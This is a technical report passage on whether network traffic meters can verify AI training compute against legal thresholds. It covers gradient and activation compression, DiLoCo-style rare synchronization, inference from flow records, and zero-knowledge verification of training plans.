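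The *ZeRO++* paper describes its drop in quality as 1 percent, but the figures in the table give 2 percent. Almost all of the drop comes from compressing the gradients. With 8-bit parameters and uncompressed gradients, the loss matched the baseline to three decimal places. Using 4-bit gradients for only the first half of the run left a gap of 0.6 percent.

### 8-bit and 4-bit gradients in 2025 and 2026

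Sending gradients in 8 bits no longer requires custom communication software. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GeoFP8* that NCCL has supported an 8-bit floating-point format since early 2025. They trained Llama-style models with 300 and 600 million parameters, using 32-bit gradients for communication in some runs and 8-bit gradients in others. The 8-bit runs sent 75 percent fewer gradient bytes, and their prediction error during training stayed reasonably close to that of the 32-bit runs.

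Tests of the finished models gave less clear results. With one standard way of scaling 8-bit values, the 600-million-parameter model matched the four-byte version on only 4 of 14 tasks. But the model trained with two-byte gradients, which many developers use routinely, matched it on only 7, so some of the differences may be noise. Wang and colleagues improved the 8-bit results by transforming the gradients before rounding in the 13 layers where values most often hit the format's limits. This doesn't add to the gradient data the accelerators exchange.

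On 64 accelerators, plain 8-bit gradients shortened training of the larger model by 10.8 percent, and the improved version shortened it by 7.6 percent. *Pier* (2025) similarly puts the practical saving from compression at 10 to 20 percent of training time if model quality has to be maintained. Compression saves much more time on slow networks. *ZeRO++* made training up to 2.16 times faster on servers with one InfiniBand connection each, but at most 1.3 times faster on servers with eight. A developer with a fast network therefore has some reason to use 8-bit gradients, but little reason to accept the complications of hundredfold compression.

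The method of exchange matters more for 4-bit gradients, because in a ring each accelerator would have to round the partial sum to 4 bits before passing it on, and the errors would build up. *ZeRO++* avoids this with an all-to-all, in which each accelerator sends compressed slices of its gradient directly to the accelerators responsible for them. Those accelerators restore the values to higher precision before adding them. The all-to-all sends the same number of bytes as a ring would with values of the same bit width.

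SDP4Bit, a more recent method that *SCAPE* (2026) summarizes, also compresses the parameters to 4 bits. It sends the changes in the parameters instead of their full values. Wang and colleagues point out that its developers judged quality only by validation loss, and found in their own experiments that models with similar loss can differ on other tests.

Compression can also leave training unchanged. *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a lossless method for gradients, parameters and activations. These values tend to follow a bell curve, so some exponents (the part of a number that sets its rough size) are much more common than others, and the software gives the common ones shorter codes. In the usual two-byte format, the exponent takes 8 of the 16 bits. If the codes averaged 3 bits, w would fall from 2 to about 1.4. Two runs could then produce identical models with the same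 number of operations and still differ by 30 percent in byte count. The saving would also vary with the data, so even a verifier with the full source code couldn't calculate w exactly.

### Activations are harder to compress

Compressing weight gradients doesn't affect tensor-parallel traffic, which gives the better estimate of compute. That traffic consists of activations and their gradients. Error feedback is hard to apply to it because each batch produces new activations and gradients, so the error left over from one batch has no obvious place in the next.

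Liu and colleagues tested 4-bit compression of both tensor and pipeline traffic while training Qwen-7B for 10,000 steps on eight H100 accelerators. The table shows the final loss with their method at two group sizes and with TahQuant, an earlier method for compressing pipeline traffic.

| Compression | Loss, tensor traffic compressed | Loss, pipeline traffic compressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.151 | 2.151 |
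| FP4Quant, groups of 64 | 2.231 | 2.153 |
| FP4Quant, groups of 256 | 3.062 | 2.163 |
| TahQuant | 3.485 | 2.165 |

Sending pipeline traffic in four bits made almost no difference. Tensor parallelism needs several exchanges in every layer, so rounding errors enter at many more points. Even with the smallest groups of values, the loss rose by 0.08, and with TahQuant the model's scores on two multiple-choice exams fell to roughly chance. Larger groups need fewer scale factors, but going from 64 to 256 values per group would save less than a tenth of the bytes.

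The experiment was probably easier than pretraining from scratch. The uncompressed model scored 54 percent on a Chinese exam after training on mathematical web pages, which suggests that the run started from a model that had already learned Chinese.

However, developers have more to gain from compressing tensor traffic. Doing so made training 1.4 times faster in this test with groups of 64, while compressing pipeline traffic made it about 1 percent faster. If the technique matures, a verifier won't be able to assume that activations take two bytes each. In the Llama configuration with 128 replicas, tensor traffic would fall from 237 gigabytes per accelerator per step to about 67, and the ordinary formula would underestimate the compute by a factor of 3.6.

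### Assuming the strongest known compression

A developer can change w fourfold without intending to hide a training run. Switching from four-byte to one-byte (8-bit) gradients to save time, for example, cuts the gradient byte count to a quarter. The 8-bit format is now part of a standard library, and DeepSeek-V3 used 8-bit arithmetic in large-scale training. A verifier should expect any value of w from 4 down to 1 in ordinary runs, and perhaps 0.5 in the near future.

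Hundredfold compression usually requires a modified optimizer. *From O(mn) to O(r^2)* (2026), for example, adapts low-rank communication to Adam. Compression at this level is no longer limited to small models. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) reports 146-fold compression with negligible loss of quality for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model whose replicas also synchronized rarely. Rahman uses 150-fold compression as the default in a simulator.

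A verifier could respond by always assuming the strongest compression demonstrated so far. The smallest plausible w gives the largest P × K that could have produced a reading, so the true value should be lower. If the verifier also knows the batch size, it can use this maximum to set an upper limit on compute.

That limit would be far higher than the computation actually used. The 70-billion-parameter run described earlier used 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold, and sent 140 petabytes per accelerator with two-byte gradients. If the verifier assumed that the developer had compressed those gradients 150-fold, the estimate would be 1.3 × 10^26 operations, above both the European and Californian thresholds. If the verifier also allowed for a batch as large as DeepSeek-V4's, the estimate would rise to 3 × 10^27.

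If the batch size is known and the run uses two-byte gradients, it would have to stay below about 6.7 × 10^22 operations to pass the European test, which is roughly enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.6 trillion tokens. With four-byte gradients, the run would have to stay below half that number of operations. Developers could lower their estimates by compressing gradients more, so the rule would encourage compression, which makes the meter less informative.

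Assuming 4-bit gradients is more practical and would put the 70-billion-parameter run at 3.4 × 10^24 operations, safely below the European threshold. But this limit holds only if the developer doesn't compress the gradients further, which the verifier would have to establish by inspecting the training software. The verifier couldn't rely on further compression producing a poor model, because the legal thresholds apply to the number of operations regardless of model quality.

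Tensor-parallel traffic gives a tighter limit. On present evidence, compressing activations to 4 bits reduces quality somewhat, so a cautious verifier might allow for compression by a factor of four to eight instead of 150. Lucid Computing makes a similar allowance for pipeline activations in its design for limiting traffic. It notes that the published results it relies on, at 2 to 4 bits, come from fine-tuning models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and it calls such compression unproven for pretraining the largest models. The allowance would not help with a run that doesn't use tensor parallelism.

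Compression weakens lower limits much less. Developers normally use at most about four bytes per gradient entry, so if a verifier can establish that the 140 petabytes were gradients from plain data parallelism, P × K was at least half of what the two-byte formula gives, and larger if the gradients were compressed.

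## Training runs that synchronize rarely

Developers can reduce traffic between replicas through low-communication training, in which each replica trains alone for many steps between synchronizations. If they combine this with gradient compression, the reductions multiply. In a run that used both methods to train a 72-billion-parameter model, each replica sent about 8,000 times fewer bytes to the others than ordinary training would have required.

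### From local SGD to DiLoCo

The simplest way to synchronize rarely is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a basic training method that takes a small step against the gradient of each batch. In local SGD, every replica starts with the same parameters and takes H steps on its own data. The replicas then average their parameters and continue from the average. The idea goes back to the 1990s and became popular in federated learning, where devices such as phones train a shared model on data that stays on the device.

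*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for Distributed Low-Communication, adapted the idea to language models at Google DeepMind. It replaces the simple average with a second optimizer. Each replica takes H inner steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam, then subtracts its current parameters from those it had at the last synchronization. This difference, the pseudo-gradient, has one entry per parameter, like an ordinary gradient, but reflects H steps of training instead of one. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients, and an outer optimizer uses the average to update the parameters from the last synchronization. All replicas continue from this updated copy.

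Suppose a parameter was 1.00 at the last synchronization, and two replicas have since moved it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting 0.08 from 1.00 gives 0.92, the same result as local SGD. DiLoCo's outer optimizer instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves further. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly by comparison.

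### Traffic per inner step

A pseudo-gradient has as many entries as an ordinary gradient, so one synchronization moves as much data as one ordinary all-reduce, or about 2wP bytes per replica. The replicas synchronize only once every H steps, and compression may divide the data by a further factor, c. On average,

bytes sent per replica per inner step ≈ 2wP/(Hc),

where w is the number of bytes per entry before compression. The formula for estimating compute from gradient traffic changes from C ≈ 3TB/w to

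C ≈ 3THcB/w.

A verifier who applies the ordinary formula will underestimate compute by a factor of H times c.

The table applies this to the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 2 trillion tokens in 500,000 steps. It assumes four-byte values before compression. The last column shows the compute a verifier would calculate with the ordinary formula and the correct batch size.

| Setting | Average sent per replica per step | Sent per replica over the run | Apparent compute |
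|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 560 GB | 280 PB | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| H = 100 | 5.6 GB | 2.8 PB | 8.4 × 10^21 |
| H = 100, 146-fold compression | 38 MB | 19 TB | 5.8 × 10^19 |

All three runs perform 8.4 × 10^23 operations, but their byte counts differ by a factor of up to 14,600. The run in the last row transfers only 19 terabytes, about as much data as loading the finished model 140 times at two bytes per parameter.

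Frequent readings help less here than in ordinary training, where the number of traffic bursts gives the number of optimizer steps. If a run synchronizes only once every 100 steps (H = 100), a verifier would count 5,000 bursts for 500,000 steps and could easily mistake the run for one of 5,000 steps.

### Experiments from 2023 to 2026

The first DiLoCo experiments used models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model trained for 64,000 steps and synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500), or only 128 times in total. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained with ordinary data parallelism using the same compute and data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin later used the same interval in their two-server test.

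Both models started from a checkpoint already trained for 24,000 steps. If several replicas had shared that pretraining and synchronized at every step, it would have produced over 99 percent of the run's traffic. But the pretraining wasn't essential, since starting DiLoCo from scratch raised perplexity by only about 0.1.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, split the model into fragments that synchronize at different times, let replicas keep training while data is in transit, and sent pseudo-gradients in four bits. Only the four-bit format reduces the number of bytes. The other two changes lower the peak data rate and the time replicas spend waiting.

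With H = 100, a 1-billion-parameter model exchanged 400 times less data than in ordinary training and reached about the same loss. The paper gives the totals as 441 terabytes for ordinary training and 1.1 terabytes with H = 100, but these absolute figures are doubtful. Sending 441 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take about 980 hours, and the paper lists only 109 hours for the whole run at that speed. The figures may be in terabits, which would not affect the ratio.

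Simulations of Streaming DiLoCo are further evidence that the data rate between replicas is a poor guide to model size. To keep accelerators computing 95 percent of the time, the method needed 2.0 gigabits per second for a 1-billion-parameter model, 1.4 for 10 billion parameters and 1.1 for 100 billion. The required rate fell because larger models take longer per step, which leaves more time for sending data.

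Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, studied how DiLoCo's results change with model size when it synchronizes every 30 steps (H = 30). They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted formulas to the results and tested the predictions at 4 and 10 billion. DiLoCo improved relative to ordinary training as models grew and, as predicted, outperformed it at the two largest sizes. They report that communication fell more than a hundredfold. Synchronizing every 30 steps explains only a 30-fold reduction. DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches, and the smaller number of steps this requires for the same data may account for some of the rest.

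The company Prime Intellect had already tried the method over the internet in late 2024. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days. Up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s, took part at once. Synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100) and sending one-byte values instead of four-byte ones cut traffic between servers 400-fold. Each server trained alone for about 38 minutes and then synchronized, which took a median of 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States and 469 seconds worldwide. The accelerators therefore spent 83 to 96 percent of the time computing.

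According to the report, training was 80 percent complete at step 74,700, which implies about 930 synchronizations in all. A server that took part throughout would have sent less than 20 gigabytes per synchronization, or under 20 terabytes in total. Ordinary training with four-byte gradients would have required it to send about 7 petabytes.

The largest of these runs is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with suitable hardware could join, typically with a server of eight Nvidia B200s, and that up to 20 participants contributed to each update. The run used H = 30, and each participant sent one value in 64, with two bits for the value and 12 for its position. Error feedback kept the unsent part for later rounds. Sending 14 bits for every 64 values gives the 146-fold compression figure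 relative to four-byte gradients, or 73-fold relative to two-byte gradients.

Sparse pseudo-gradients don't suit an all-reduce, so the formula above doesn't describe this run well. Each participant uploaded its compressed pseudo-gradient, about 2 gigabytes, to a cloud storage service and downloaded everyone else's. With 20 participants, each received about 37 gigabytes per round. In an ordinary ring all-reduce, each would have sent about 16 terabytes and received as much over the same 30 steps. Bytes sent therefore fell about 8,000-fold, but bytes received fell only about 440-fold, which is another reason for a meter to count both directions.

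Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. They assumed connections of at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, the upload would take more than two minutes and the downloads about ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds would be consistent with these limits if they applied to each of the eight accelerators in a server instead of the whole server.

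Google has since redesigned DiLoCo, mainly to cope with hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) splits a cluster into "learners" that never wait for one another. The model has 24 fragments. At every step, each learner sends one fragment to a central synchronizer and receives an updated one, so each fragment synchronizes every 24 steps. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight learners kept 88 percent of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Developers may therefore have reason to synchronize rarely even inside a single data center with a fast network.

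The steady stream of fragments could mislead a verifier in a different way. The number of bursts would match the number of steps, but each burst would contain only a 24th of the model. A verifier who mistook each burst for a full gradient would estimate that a 12-billion-parameter model had only 500 million parameters.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports Google's headline figure for the system, a required bandwidth of 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centers. Ordinary training requires 198, a 236-fold difference. The simulation behind the lower figure also assumes four-bit values instead of 16-bit ones. Synchronizing every 24 steps with a quarter of the bits reduces the number of bytes about 96-fold. The rest of the difference comes from spreading the transfers over more time, which lowers the required bandwidth but not the number of bytes.

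The table summarizes the results. Where the source compares the run with ordinary training, the ordinary result comes first.

| Run | Parameters | H | Reduction in traffic between replicas | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | 500 | 500-fold | Perplexity 15.30 and 15.02 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 100 | 400-fold | Loss 2.67 and 2.66 |
| Charles and colleagues, 8 replicas | 2.4 billion | 30 | 30-fold per step | Loss 2.326 and 2.351 |
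| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 100 | 400-fold | No ordinary run to compare |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 30 | 8,000-fold sent, 440-fold received | No ordinary run to compare |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 24 | At least 24-fold | Text accuracy 70.1% and 69.8% |

The two internet runs are the largest, but they are weaker evidence about quality because nobody trained the same model on the same data in the ordinary way. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 percent after training on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored lower, with 80.6 percent to Llama's 84.3 percent. Differences in training data could easily account for gaps of this size.

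### What rare synchronization costs

Replicas drift further apart the longer they train alone. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9 percent while cutting communication 20-fold. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) gives byte counts for a similar comparison on two servers. Raising H from 128 to 512 cut total traffic from 94.0 to 23.6 gigabytes, very close to the fourfold reduction that the formula predicts. Perplexity rose from 35.35 to 36.37, compared with 34.13 for ordinary training. With four servers, however, the run with H = 128 did better than ordinary training, so the differences may partly be noise.

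Adding replicas also raises the loss. With eight replicas, Charles and colleagues measured a loss 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training for their smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. With two replicas, the largest model did slightly better than in ordinary training. The outer optimizer helped at every size they tried even with a single replica, when there were no other replicas to synchronize with.

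Accuracy falls partly because pseudo-gradients from different replicas are nearly at right angles to one another. The average of eight equally long vectors at right angles is only about a third as long as each of them, so the outer update becomes too small. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team corrected for this by averaging lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, using this method for all parameters except the token embeddings raised average text accuracy from 52.7 to 54.5 percent.

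*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by the research group Epoch AI, converts these losses into compute. Going from one replica to eight reduces quality about as much as training with 1.5 times less compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 replicas would need about six times as many operations as a centralized run of equal quality. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Because extra operations count toward the legal thresholds, a developer who synchronized rarely might reach a threshold with a weaker model than usual, while sending far fewer bytes.

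Some attempts have failed. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team cites *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training during pretraining. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes two runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that became unstable and broke down within about 900 steps. Both runs kept training for five steps while synchronization data was in transit, as Streaming DiLoCo allows, but did not split the model into fragments.

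Compression has limits here too. In the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, compressing pseudo-gradients to four bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but compressing them to two bits raised it by 32 percent. Covenant-72B used two-bit values successfully, with error feedback and a different method for choosing which values to send. A verifier therefore couldn't derive a general maximum for c from one compression method's failure.

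### Traffic inside a replica

Rare synchronization reduces only the traffic between replicas. If a replica spans several accelerators, they still have to exchange parameters or activations at every step. For example, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used full sharding across the eight accelerators in each server.

Suppose each replica of the 70-billion-parameter model also occupies eight accelerators and shards everything among them. With two-byte values and one micro-batch per step, each accelerator sends about 370 gigabytes to the other seven each step. It also handles an eighth of the traffic between replicas.

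| Sent per accelerator over the run | Inside the replica | Between replicas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 184 PB | 35 PB | 219 PB |
| H = 100 | 184 PB | 0.35 PB | 184 PB |
| H = 100, 146-fold compression | 184 PB | 0.002 PB | 184 PB |

A meter on the links between servers would record 14,600 times less traffic in the last row than in the first, but a meter covering all the accelerator's links would record only 16 percent less. More micro-batches per step would shrink that 16 percent difference further.

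Compute estimates based on tensor-parallel traffic would also remain valid, because they don't depend on how often replicas synchronize. The batch-size estimate would fail, because it compares tensor-parallel traffic with gradient traffic.

Small models are the main exception. At 18 bytes per parameter, an H100 can hold the data structures needed to train a model with about 4 billion parameters, so a replica could run on one accelerator with no internal traffic. However, a dense model that small would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold. Developers could fit larger models by moving some of these structures to host memory, but a complete meter would then count the traffic over PCIe.

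Large runs may also have many copies of the model in each location. Each learner in Google's system is a smaller data-parallel job whose copies still combine their gradients at every step. If Meta had divided its 128 copies of Llama 3.1 405B into eight learners of 16, gradient traffic inside each learner would have been about 11.9 gigabytes per accelerator per step, compared with 12.6 without the division. A verifier metering each accelerator would barely notice the change, even though traffic between the learners would fall at least 24-fold.

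The route that pseudo-gradients take also affects the reading. INTELLECT-1's software calculates and compresses them on the CPU, so the accelerator's PCIe connection carries full-size parameters while the network carries one-byte values. In Google's system, each learner copies its updated model to host memory after every step so that the synchronizer can fetch a fragment without interrupting training. For a learner with one copy of the model, those transfers could total about half the bytes that an ordinary all-reduce would send. Only a 24th of that data continues to the network, so a meter at the accelerator would record far more than one at the building's external connection.

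Some developers also split a single model over the internet, which requires reducing the traffic inside a replica. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model with pipeline parallelism and made the activations up to 100 times smaller by restricting them to a limited set of patterns. This compression is much stronger than the four-bit activations tested by Liu and colleagues, so a verifier shouldn't assume that pipeline traffic will stay close to its usual size. The result doesn't show that tensor-parallel traffic can shrink as much.

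### How large these runs have become

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times fewer than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026 as the largest run of its kind, used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula. That is within Epoch AI's range, so the run did not narrow the gap. Its total was about a twentieth of the European threshold.

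Epoch AI estimated that the compute of internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of the largest AI training runs had recently grown fivefold a year. Internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because small companies and volunteers will struggle to gather enough chips. It considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle because developers haven't yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic.

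Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A training network that sustained this speed for 100 days would perform 2 × 10^25 operations, about twice the European threshold.

Companies that already own several large data centers don't face the same shortage of chips, so the thousandfold gap is weak evidence of what they could do. Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, the run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

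The evidence that the method matches ordinary training also comes from runs much smaller than those the laws cover. The largest direct comparison above was between two 5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each model took about 3 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly 1/300 of the European threshold. The trend that Charles and colleagues found suggests that quality should hold up at larger sizes, but nobody has published a direct comparison near the threshold.

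## What production networks reveal about jobs and cluster size

Switches and network cards can produce flow records, which could show how many accelerators trained a model together by listing which ones exchanged data. A flow is a stream of data from one address to another, and its record gives the sender, receiver, start and end times, and number of bytes. An accelerator's byte total can't show the size of the group, because in an ordinary all-reduce each accelerator sends almost the same amount in a large group as in a much larger one.

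Training produces unusually regular network traffic. @Scale's *Alibaba HPN* describes a network that Alibaba built for training language models. General cloud computing produces millions of small flows, while a training server produces a few periodic bursts that can reach 400 gigabits per second. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), the model's architecture and the way developers divide it determine which accelerators exchange data and which transfers must wait for others. A verifier has to infer the job from the transfers.

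### From partners and timing to n and K

Suppose twelve accelerators sit in twelve different servers, so everything they exchange crosses the scale-out network. One day of flow records shows this pattern.

| Accelerators | Partners | Timing | Sent by each accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | One another, in a ring | A burst every 10 seconds | 6 GB per burst |
| B1 to B4 | One another, in a ring | A burst every 10 seconds | 6 GB per burst |
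| A1 and B1, A2 and B2, and so on | Each other | Small messages between bursts | 1.07 GB every 10 seconds |
| C1 to C4 | One another, in a ring | A burst every 3 seconds | 2 GB per burst |

Accelerators that exchange data, directly or through others, belong to the same job. The A and B accelerators form one job of eight, and the C accelerators form another of four. The verifier must first exclude storage servers and other shared services, which would otherwise seem to link every job in the building.

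In the larger job, the small one-to-one messages show which members are pipeline neighbors, and therefore that the model has two stages. The bursts show which groups combine gradients. Each group has four members, so there are four replicas (n = 4). A burst every 10 seconds means 8,640 steps in the day (K = 8,640).

Sorting the bytes by partner also lets a verifier estimate the model's parameter count, batch size and training compute. In a ring of four, each accelerator sends one and a half gradients, so a 6-gigabyte burst implies a 4-gigabyte gradient. At two bytes per value, that is 2 billion parameters per stage and 4 billion in all. At a model width of 4,096, each token's activations take 8,192 bytes, so the pipeline messages imply about 131,000 tokens per replica per step. The global batch is then about 524,000 tokens, and the formula C ≈ 6PTK gives 1.1 × 10^20 operations for the day.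 The verifier has to know or assume the width and the number format, and interleaved pipeline stages would inflate the result.

The C accelerators have no pipeline traffic, so their batch size is still unknown. But the verifier now knows that four chips worked together all day. If they are H100s, which can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in a two-byte format, the job used no more than 3.5 × 10^20 operations, an upper limit that can't be calculated from gradient bytes alone.

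### Alibaba's inference from burst timing

Alibaba Cloud already does part of this reasoning to find network failures in a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs, which customers rent for training (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *SkeletonHunter*). Its system sends test messages between the network cards of each job. Testing every pair in a job with 2,048 cards would take 34 minutes, so the system infers which pairs exchange training data and tests only those, which takes 25 seconds.

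Alibaba can't see how customers divide their models. For privacy, security and stability, it also doesn't modify the software in their containers (the isolated environments where their programs run) to record connections. The system instead relies on the throughput of each network card, measured once a second.

Cards that serve the same part of the model in different replicas have traffic bursts with the same rhythm. The system converts each card's throughput into frequencies and groups the cards with similar results. It looks for groups of nearly equal size whose average size divides the number of cards in the job, and it never puts two cards from one server in the same group. The group size is the number of replicas. Delays between groups indicate the order of the pipeline stages, because earlier stages burst first.

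For example, in a job with 512 GPUs and eight replicas, each with eight pipeline stages of eight GPUs, a GPU needs network connections to only nine of the other 511. This is the number we would expect for a GPU in a middle stage, which has seven counterparts in other replicas and two pipeline neighbors.

The method is promising for byte meters because it needs only timed byte counts, not a record of which cards communicate with each other. However, Alibaba already knows which cards belong to each job, and its system uses the job's size to work out the number of replicas. The system's success therefore doesn't show that an outsider could find the job's size from the same readings.

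The system's published accuracy is also for a different task, detecting network failures. Over six months, it detected 4,816 of them, with 98.2 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall. These figures give the inferred groups some indirect support, because a system that often overlooked connections in use would have left them untested and missed more failures. But the recall may be overstated, since Liu and colleagues learned of missed failures from customers, who may not have reported them all. They also don't say how often the inferred number of replicas was correct, and they warn that the inference can fail when customers are debugging software or using new forms of parallelism.

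### Complications in real clusters

Many training clusters connect the first network card of every server to one set of switches, the second card to another set, and so on. Each set of matching cards is called a rail. When data has to change rails, the communication software moves it over NVLink inside the server first, so network traffic stays within each rail. Flow records alone would therefore make the 512-GPU job look like eight 64-GPU jobs. A verifier could correct this by assigning all the cards in a server to the same job. That would usually work in Alibaba's cloud, where 83 percent of containers have eight cards, the typical number in a training server.

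Larger scale-up networks can also hide replicas. *Rail-only* includes a configuration for a trillion-parameter model in which 64 GPUs combine their gradients, 32 in each of two scale-up networks. If the GPUs first sum the gradients within each network, each GPU needs only one partner in the other network, and a verifier would infer two replicas instead of 64. For another configuration, *Rail-only* gives about 300 gigabytes of traffic between GPU pairs on the fastest links and about 6 gigabytes through the network cards. Flow records from the scale-out network would cover only about 2 percent of those bytes.

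Counting steps can also be harder than in the example. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, a 2025 paper from Meta, explains that accelerators often exchange gradients and sharded parameters while computing, which can make the bursts less distinct. Step times also vary. *Holmes* reports measurements across tens of thousands of GPUs in which some steps took more than twice as long as normal. If one step in ten took twice as long, dividing the length of the run by the normal step time would overestimate K by 10 percent. Counting the bursts individually would avoid this error.

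A single switch might provide enough data to count steps. *FlowPulse* (2025) detects faults by checking whether the traffic through each switch repeats as expected, without combining records from different switches. In preliminary tests of a ring all-reduce on a network with 32 lower-level switches, it identified one faulty link with a 1.5 percent corruption rate. The same regularity should help with counting steps, although the tests covered only fault detection.

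How hard it is to separate jobs depends on the site. Alibaba's system monitors about 2,000 jobs at once, each using around 20 network cards on average. The SIGCOMM tutorial *Ethernet Networking for AI workloads* describes training jobs that commonly fill a whole GPU cluster. In such a cluster, a verifier could simply count the chips. But Meta's largest jobs can span several data center buildings, so records from one building would show only part of the job.

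Long runs may also appear as several jobs in succession. More than half of Alibaba's containers lasted less than an hour, and the longest in the published distributions lasted about 19 days. A verifier would have to link the jobs in a months-long run, perhaps by matching the model size and the pattern of groups.

The choice of time window matters when servers rarely synchronize. INTELLECT-1's servers trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, so half an hour of network records could have made this one job look like up to 14 unrelated jobs. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a cloud storage service, so a search for machines that communicated directly wouldn't have linked them.

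### Checking the network against a committed plan

Published descriptions of models are often too incomplete to confirm a configuration inferred from traffic. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes making developers commit to a configuration in advance.

The developer first writes a plan for one training step, including every operation, the batch size and how the accelerators divide the work. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of this plan, the training data and the initial parameters. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes, and publishing only the hash lets the developer keep the plan secret. The commitment can also include a maximum number of operations for the run.

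During training, the auditor's network taps record fingerprints of the data moving between servers. Network cards with signed firmware could record these instead, but the auditor would then have to trust the cards' manufacturer. The accelerators also publish fingerprints of six sets of intermediate values for each layer at every step.

The auditor later picks some steps to check. The developer reruns them from saved parameters and produces a zero-knowledge proof. Without revealing the underlying data, the proof shows that the planned operations produce the sampled values and that these values match the fingerprints from the accelerators and the network. The proof system also keeps a running total of operations, calculated from the plan, and checks it against the declared maximum.

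This design takes the number of replicas and the batch size from the developer's plan and uses network traffic to count steps independently, not to estimate compute from bytes. If the taps record more collective operations than the declared steps require, the developer has trained for longer than stated. A model with more layers than declared would also change the volume of traffic between servers. As Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge, the step count works only if servers communicate at every step, so it could fail for low-communication training.

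The proofs cover only the sampled steps. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps at random, the chance of missing a deviation that affects 1 percent of all steps is about 4 in 100,000. But in a run of 100,000 steps, a single altered step has only a 1 percent chance of being sampled. This matters little for a compute threshold, because one step is such a small part of the total.

The proposal also assumes that the taps cover every link between servers and that a rerun reproduces the original values bit for bit. The basic design covers only the pretraining of dense models at one site, which excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. The taps do not observe NVLink traffic, so the auditor has no independent record of tensor parallelism inside a server.

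Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. One is matching the bytes on a cable to values in the model, which is difficult because NCCL's settings change the order of the bytes and a ring all-reduce sends partial sums. They consider the zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass the greatest risk. Nobody has demonstrated one for a language model with even a million parameters in the number formats that GPUs use, and they would have to redesign the method if the proof failed. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

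They also estimate that verification would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the increase would come from making the calculations exactly repeatable, which is the only part they measured. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, exact repeatability slowed each step by 1.6 percent for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent for sequences of 8,192. The test used a single server, so it did not measure the cost or reliability of observing the network. Checking only a declared compute limit would need relatively few proofs, which they estimate would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

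### The price of partner data

Collecting flow records requires access to switches, network cards or cables, and the records reveal much more about the operator's work than a byte total does. In the twelve-accelerator example, anyone with the records could work out how the developer split the model, how long each step took and roughly how large the model was. Competitors could use this to judge how efficiently the developer trains.

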